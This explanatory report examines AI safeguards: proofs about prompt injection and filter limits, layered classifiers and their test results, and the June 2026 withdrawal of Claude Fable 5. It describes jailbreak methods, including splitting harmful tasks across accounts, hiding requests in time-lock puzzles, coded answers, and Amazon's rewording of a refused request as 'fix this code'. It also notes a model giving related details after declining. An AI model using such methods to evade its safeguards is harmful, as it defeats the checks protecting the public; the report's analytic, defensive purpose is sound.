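Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can fully solve the problem. They first ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

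½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the guesser is wrong 1 percent of the time. They then show that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that decide what the model does. Finally, they argue that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee that the model will react identically to every possible way of encoding the same content.

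Raw tokens certainly overlap, since the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. The model's later internal states also carry context, and the paper assumes that these overlap without proving it. The last step of the proof shows only that training cannot guarantee perfect behavior, not that every trained model will fail. The paper's summary, that perfect prevention is "impossible", is therefore somewhat stronger than the proof supports.

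Its most useful part may be the list of designs that the theorem does not cover. A model could process instructions and data in separate components, or its architecture could block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. A developer can also leave the model as it is and have ordinary software decide which actions to permit. David C recommends a simple rule of this last kind, that when a model reads material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could not send a resignation letter, however persuasive the email was. The agent could still write a misleading summary, and it would be less convenient, since many people want an assistant that both reads and answers their mail. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

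Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as if it were program code. The comparison supports patience more than despair, because engineers got buffer overflows under control largely by redesigning processors, operating systems and programming languages, which took about three decades.

### Harm that the text does not reveal

Some failures would remain even if a classifier understood every word of a request. Anthropic treats requests to find security vulnerabilities as ambiguous, since both defenders and attackers make them. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and one of them is a criminal. A classifier that sees only the request has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either blocks 999 legitimate users or allows the criminal's request. More training data would not change this, because the text does not show which sender is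 the criminal. The developer needs other information to tell them apart, such as who its customers are, which Anthropic checks before giving anyone access to Mythos 5.

A harmful project can also consist of harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) mentions a science fiction plot by Isaac Asimov in which several robots, all forbidden to hurt people, each perform one innocent step of a poisoning. Someone could similarly ask a model for the components of a malicious program in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss this because each request is harmless on its own.

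An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. How much this helps depends on how much work the attacker must still do to combine the answers. An attacker who can turn very basic information into a weapon design already knows how to design the weapon. One who also needs the model for the overall plan has to reveal more of the goal. A developer that monitors an account's whole history can sometimes recognize the pattern, but not if the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

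Glukhov and colleagues add two formal results about filters that judge text by its meaning. One applies Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether its behavior is acceptable. A perfect filter for malicious code is therefore impossible in theory. The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, as the paper acknowledges, but virus detection has proved difficult on real computers too.

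The other result is about coded answers. For any forbidden text and any harmless text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. Suppose a filter checks only the model's answer, has no information about which codes the user knows, and must block anything the user could decode into forbidden text. It then has to block every answer or none. The argument is valid, but only for this very restricted kind of filter. It does not apply to filters that also check the user's request, and the paper did not cover detectors that use the model's internal signals. Few customers need encrypted answers, so a developer could probably block most of them with little effect on customers.

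Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and rely more on access controls and user monitoring. Developers of the leading models now use both, so the paper on balance supports the current approach.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

A filter that screens every prompt has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this difference can be a weakness. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that are quick to create but take a known, large amount of computing to decode. An attacker hides a forbidden request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The filter lacks the computing power to tell it from a harmless prompt, but the model has enough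 to decode the request and then carries it out.

The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept, and that the model looks for these puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues construct this model themselves and concede that its behavior may be contrived. They have therefore proved that no filter that uses little compute can protect every possible model, but not that the filter around any particular commercial model must fail. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, goes well beyond this result. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026 under a milder title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

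The theorem on prompts covers only filters outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the related criticism that such filters have no access to what happens inside the model, where much of the useful evidence is. By contrast, the first layer of Fable 5's safeguards is a probe of the model's internal signals, which might detect a hidden request if the model decoded it. A time-lock puzzle also only delays a reader. A developer that stores conversations can later use as much computing power on a suspicious one as the model did, and then ban the account, although the attacker will already have the first answer.

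Ball and colleagues also show that a malicious model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. However, their proof requires an artificial definition of harm, in which an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. An ordinary harmful answer, such as a working recipe for a poison, has to be useful to a person, which gives a filter something to detect.

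### Proofs that claim more

The most ambitious proof is the one behind NIST's announcement, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). It builds on Kurt Gödel's discovery that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as such a set of rules and concludes that some harmful prompts will always evade them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the guardrails cannot verify is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. That statement is about how complex the prompt is, not whether it is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids any prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and no checker can prove how complex most of them are, as the theorem requires, yet a one-line program catches every one. A policy about harmful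 meaning is much harder to enforce, but the proof does not depend on that difference, so it cannot explain why harmful prompts get through. Vassilev gives better practical advice, which is to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules, because an attack that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, but it applies only to a narrow kind of defense, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. For example, a harmless prompt might gradually turn into a dangerous one as its danger score rises from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as safe. The program leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged the prompt that scores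 exactly 0.5, which does not count as safe.

A developer could allow for that by setting the limit a little lower than necessary. But if the danger rises steeply enough near the limit, some prompts clearly above it also get through. The theorem does not cover a classifier that blocks prompts, because blocking is the kind of sudden jump it excludes. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, filters on the model's answers and human review. Their theorem is correct, but it leaves out most of the safeguards that large developers use.

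An experiment from July 2026 shows a limit for simple filters but provides little evidence about better ones. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put several kinds of filter around a range of current models and gave the filters more and more computing power. The rate of harmful answers fell each time and then leveled off above zero. But the researchers judged harm by keywords, and most of the filters relied on keywords too. An answer can contain suspicious words and be harmless, so some of the remaining "harm" may be measurement error. More computing power also cannot help a filter that looks for the wrong thing.

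### What would count against the developers' view

None of these results shows how often a deployed system must fail. A system that fails once in a hundred attacks and one that fails once in ten million are both imperfect, but the difference between them matters to the public. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect virus detector, yet virus detectors are still worth having. OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk from prompt injection substantially, though it doubts that anyone will eliminate it. Such a reduction is plausible, given how much longer AISI's specialists took to break a later model than an earlier one.

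The theorems showing that perfection is impossible also do not excuse any particular failure. They apply to all four companies whose models FAR.AI attacked, so they cannot explain the wide gap between the best and worst results.

The prediction that prompt injection will never go away would look wrong if somebody built a model that separates commands from content by design, works about as well as today's models, and withstands experts' attempts to hijack it. Developers dealt with SQL injection in roughly this way. For jailbreaks, the best counterevidence would be a useful general-purpose model that skilled and well-paid attackers failed to break over several years. That record would not be proof, but it would make "probably impossible" look like a bad forecast. A formal guarantee covering the whole deployed system would be even stronger evidence. Ambiguous requests would remain a problem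 even then, because no classifier can infer a stranger's intentions from words that an honest person would also use.

Developers accept that some failures will remain partly because they expect each round of fixes to make the next attack take more work. If AISI's specialists began breaking new models faster again, despite the money companies spend on safeguards, the remaining failures would be easy to find, and releasing a dangerous model with them would be much harder to justify.

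## Layered safeguards and the blocking of harmless requests

Developers don't expect any single safeguard to stop every attack, so they use several, an approach called defense in depth. An attacker then has to get past all of them. This helps more if the layers miss different attacks. However, any layer that can block a request will sometimes block a harmless one.

### The path of one request

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to look for security flaws in a compiled program, which is software in the form that computers run and people can't easily read. The request may meet six layers of safeguards, though not every company uses all of them or puts them in this order.

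The first layer checks the account. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone, while organizations that want Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, must apply through a verification program. This check uses information about who is asking, which the text of a request can't supply. It doesn't show what a vetted customer will do later or who is using a stolen account. It may also establish little about ordinary customers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

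Next, an input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. It can block an openly harmful request, but it may miss one that an attacker has scattered in pieces through harmless material, because the harmful request exists only after the model has put the pieces together.

The model's own refusal training comes third. The model can use the whole conversation and usually interprets it better than a small classifier would, but it is also what the jailbreaker is trying to manipulate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on harmful requests in seven languages with the classifiers off. The model gave a harmless response 94.7 percent of the time with no standing instructions, and 99.5 percent with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's app. In a typical failure, it declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In long conversations,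 it sometimes relaxed a refusal it had already made.

A probe reads a model's internal signals, which are the numbers the model computes for each token as it works out an answer. These signals can reveal a meaning that the wording hides. But a probe detects only patterns like those in its training examples, and it can be too sensitive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

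An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. It can catch harmful content regardless of how the user asked for it, but it may miss a harmful answer in coded language if it doesn't also check the question.

The last layer is a review of stored conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests, although the attacker already has the first answers by the time the review takes place.

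An attack on Fable 5.1 by the security firm Trajectory Labs shows how a task can get past these layers. In ten sessions, the testers split a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. When they stated the real objective, the safeguards blocked them. Four of the sessions produced a working exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, which would make the breach unimportant, but it presents no test result to support this.

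### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of written rules that allow, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how these rules are turned into a filter. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. The researchers then train the classifiers on the results and on a pool of ordinary harmless requests, which helps reduce false positives.

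If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain. But this process produces no examples for harms that the rules don't cover.

Because users read an answer as it is being generated, the output classifier checks it after each token. It estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end the conversation, so later in training the researchers increasingly scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one.

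In a bounty program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get the first prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

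In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported results for an improved version of the classifiers, used to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86 percent worked on the model alone and 4.4 percent worked with the classifiers on. The classifiers required 23.7 percent more computing power. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

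In a public demonstration that month, the classifiers held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had two advantages over a real attacker: an automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that attackers were exploiting the gap between the input and output classifiers by disguising an answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Such disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly in normal use, but 32 and 49 percent under two attacks of this general kind.

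Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and answer together. This increased the compute needed for filtering by half, so they put lighter checks in front of it. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to the more compute-intensive classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model has already computed.

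Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a problem. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. The labels apply to whole answers, so ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50 percent likely to be harmful. The researchers instead weighted the training error at each token *t* by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ / τ)

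where *z*ₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph harmless without much penalty. A confident alarm during a harmless answer gets a large weight, and training corrects it firmly.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system needs roughly 1 percent extra computing, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 system, and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests, which it describes as an 87 percent drop. The saving in computing is clear, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The 87 percent figure uses the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic, so the reduction against that version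 is about a third.

The gain in security is also uncertain. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design, nearly four times as many per attempt. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that at most one of the 14 discoveries would be in the new one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system. The bounty program also found none in an intermediate version without the probe, but experts working outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

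### Where to draw the line

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
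|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 of 100 | about 22,700 |
| 1 | 98 of 100 | about 158,600 |

Lowering the threshold catches 14 more harmful requests but blocks nearly 136,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each extra harmful request caught. A classifier that separates the two groups more widely reduces this trade-off. If the harmful scores centered on 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 2 would catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests and still block only 22,700 harmless ones.

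Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average at the launch in June 2026. The rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology, and the day after the release a writer for Understanding AI set off the filter by asking "What is protein?", according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis triggered the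 filter on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index of model ability.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad filter as a way to release the model weeks or months sooner. It also explains that a narrow filter is difficult to build because useful research can involve dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. In August the company wrote more detailed rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. Most questions about symptoms and lab results then went through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for their research.

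Blocks on harmless cybersecurity requests took longer to reduce. In late June, Anthropic had added a classifier in response to an outside report, and it blocked routine coding more often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cyber blocks per session with Fable 5.1 in September. It also gives a reduction of 85 percent for biology, which is probably the August improvement again, since Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. In November, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported that blocks on Fable 5.2 were down about 55 percent from Fable 5.1.

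A developer can reduce blocks by raising a classifier's threshold or forbidding less, so a fall in blocks does not by itself show that the classifier has improved. Part of the change in Fable 5.1 came from a new policy that lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders because they have the source code. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, including the request followed earlier. Anthropic has evidence that the looser cyber filter remained strong. Fable 5.1 resisted the company's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, and the classifiers got the top score on a set of harmful cyber requests. For biology, Anthropic said in August that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous content, but it gave no miss rate to compare with the 85 percent figure.

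False positives can also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic made false positives less disruptive in its apps by having a weaker model answer flagged requests and notifying the user. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that Fable 5.2 hands cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. A student whose question about proteins is flagged still gets a competent answer, so Anthropic can set a larger safety margin than if it refused every flagged request. When Fable 5 launched, companies using the API had less protection from false positives, because a flagged request returned no answer unless they had turned on the fallback.

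An attacker who triggers the classifiers gets only what the weaker model would have provided. Anthropic found that the classifiers consistently triggered on its tests of hacking ability, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. That conclusion is sound for undisguised requests, but a jailbreak that the classifiers miss would still reach the stronger model.

Notifying the user also helps attackers, because it shows them which attempts failed. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to quietly degrade its answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Researchers objected, and by the following evening the company had switched to a visible fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologized and explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be broader and will block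 more harmless requests until the classifiers improve. Being honest with legitimate users was worth blocking those extra requests, since people who can't tell when a model is underperforming have no reason to trust any of its answers.

### When layers fail together

Three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks seem to offer excellent protection. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. In general, though, the probability that all three miss is

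P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where M₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, and P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the second layer misses an attack that the first has already missed. Multiplying the three separate miss rates gives the right answer only if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the next no more likely.

Now suppose that one kind of attack makes up 5 percent of the total and defeats every layer. At least 5 percent of attacks then get through, fifty times as many as before, even though each layer still misses only 10 percent when tested alone. If the layers' other failures are independent, the second layer misses 53 percent of what passed the first, and the third misses 95 percent of what passed both. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop almost none of the remaining attacks. An attacker who discovers the blind spot will also switch entirely to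 the kind of attack that gets through.

Developers therefore have to test the layers in combination. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of attacks from their bounty program. With refusal training alone, 14 percent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2 percent, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. So the output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the first two layers, which is the conditional rate used in the formula.

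The same paper is less careful when it estimates what an attacker could accomplish. It assumes that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a complex process, and that the steps are independent. Someone who needed detailed answers at ten steps would then get all of them 0.6 percent of the time. But a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the others, which would make complete success much more likely. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

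Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), which tested the idea of making critical software reliable by having several people write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defense problem, without cooperating, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and all the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed, because different programmers had gone wrong on the same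 difficult cases.

The tenfold excess comes from one programming problem, so the figure can't be applied to AI safeguards. Its cause probably applies to them too, and the layers around a language model have more in common than those students' programs did. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the classifier is itself a Claude model, and the classifier and the probe both learn from examples based on the same written rules.

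Developers can give layers different information so that they fail in different ways. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice, since the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure success. In that experiment, they had also trained the probe to imitate another Constitutional Classifier's judgments, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes.

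Layers that don't depend on interpreting the text are more likely to fail independently of those that do. A disguise that gets past both the probe and the classifier doesn't help an attacker pass a verification program or hide earlier failed attempts. In the 2025 demonstration, 339 serious participants held more than 300,000 conversations, or nearly 900 each on average. Anthropic let them continue because that was the purpose of the exercise, but in ordinary use it could investigate an account that kept setting off the classifiers, probably long before an attempt worked.

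## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to withdraw it worldwide. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some bypasses, and it considered this one minor. The government published little of its reasoning, so its account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI "czar".

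### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Much of this account comes from two people familiar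 with Amazon. In public, Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

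A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a license. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it blocked access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had a script sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

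Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes him as saying the government acted "reluctantly". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic first responded that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve anything. Both accounts could be largely true if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model but was willing to work on the safeguards, though it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes.

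### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the research paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

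Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, because a common way to test a fix is to run the attack it should stop.

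Amazon had found a jailbreak by the usual definition, though a small one, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic said the technique reached only the classifiers' safety margin, which is made up of probably harmless requests that are blocked as a precaution. The safeguard had failed to block something it was meant to block, but what got through was ordinary defensive work.

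No public evidence supports the officials' claim about the full abilities of Mythos. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. The NSA may have confirmed only that the technique worked, which Anthropic didn't deny.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several models less capable than Fable 5 found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration as Fable 5.

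Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They argued that other leading models also have the issue Amazon had flagged, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). However, Moussouris notes that her colleagues hadn't read the research paper, so the letter shows what the profession thought of the policy but adds little evidence about the bypass.

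Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done elsewhere. Anthropic described the flaws in the report as relatively simple, and a test that every model passes can't measure how much better the best one is. If somebody had used the same request on well-defended software with undiscovered flaws, Fable 5 might have repaired some that Haiku would have missed, and a repair shows an attacker where the flaw was. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covered only the flaws in the report.

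The administration was apparently more concerned with what the model could do without its safeguards than with the answers Amazon had obtained. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Judging the risk by the model's capabilities is a defensible precaution when nobody knows how much a new bypass technique will unlock, but it makes almost any hole in Fable 5's cyber safeguards look serious. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

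### Grounds for a recall

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's early success with single harmful questions supports that prediction, because Fable 5 would have failed a rule against any bypass before Amazon tested it.

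Administration officials put more weight on how Anthropic had responded. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another, quoted by Fox Business, accused the company of "recklessness". According to several of the outlet's sources, the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order on AI.

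The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos.

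Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication. To the extent that these other disputes influenced the order, the case is weaker evidence of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts.

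The legal basis was also unclear. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks export law could plausibly apply, because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the government didn't publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic therefore accepted that a government might stop a release, but objected to the evidence and process used in this case.

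Stamos worried about the effect on defenders. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

The security expert Bruce Schneier opposed the order for a different reason. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he agrees that nobody has a foolproof way to prevent harmful use, but thinks banning one model "won't help" because its competitors are at most a few months behind. Better "harnesses", the ordinary software that connects models to tools, already give weaker models similar abilities. A ban could cause a short delay, but that would be useful only if governments used it to coordinate, and Schneier sees no mechanism for that. He also criticizes Anthropic, calling its earlier announcement that Mythos was too dangerous for general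 release "obviously self-serving".

On the public evidence, the recall was out of proportion to the flaw, because the government removed Fable 5 from the market over answers that people could also get from models it did not recall. Unpublished evidence could change that judgment, especially if the NSA found that the technique worked on harder targets.

### The patch and its cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

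Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's account. If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the department's own specialists would have praised safeguards that it had treated as inadequate two weeks before.

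Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so nobody outside the company can weigh that number against the 99 percent. Some increase was likely, since programmers often ask a model to fix their code. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to remove the behavior would weaken the model for defenders. She titled her July article on the relaunch *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

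The benefit of the patch is less clear. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws and written the same exploit in Anthropic's tests, so for the code in Amazon's report, the patch mostly changed which model did the work. It may have reduced the risk for harder code, where Fable 5 is more capable, if the technique worked there. The 99 percent figure also applies only to the reported technique, and an attacker could look for another wording.

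### No agreed measure of severity

The two sides had no shared standard for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic considered how many harmful tasks the technique unlocked and whether weaker models could do them too. Officials considered how powerful the underlying model was and how seriously the company took their warning. Moussouris judged it by whether a defender would make the same request. People could therefore agree on what Amazon's researchers had done and still disagree about whether it was routine work or a national security threat.

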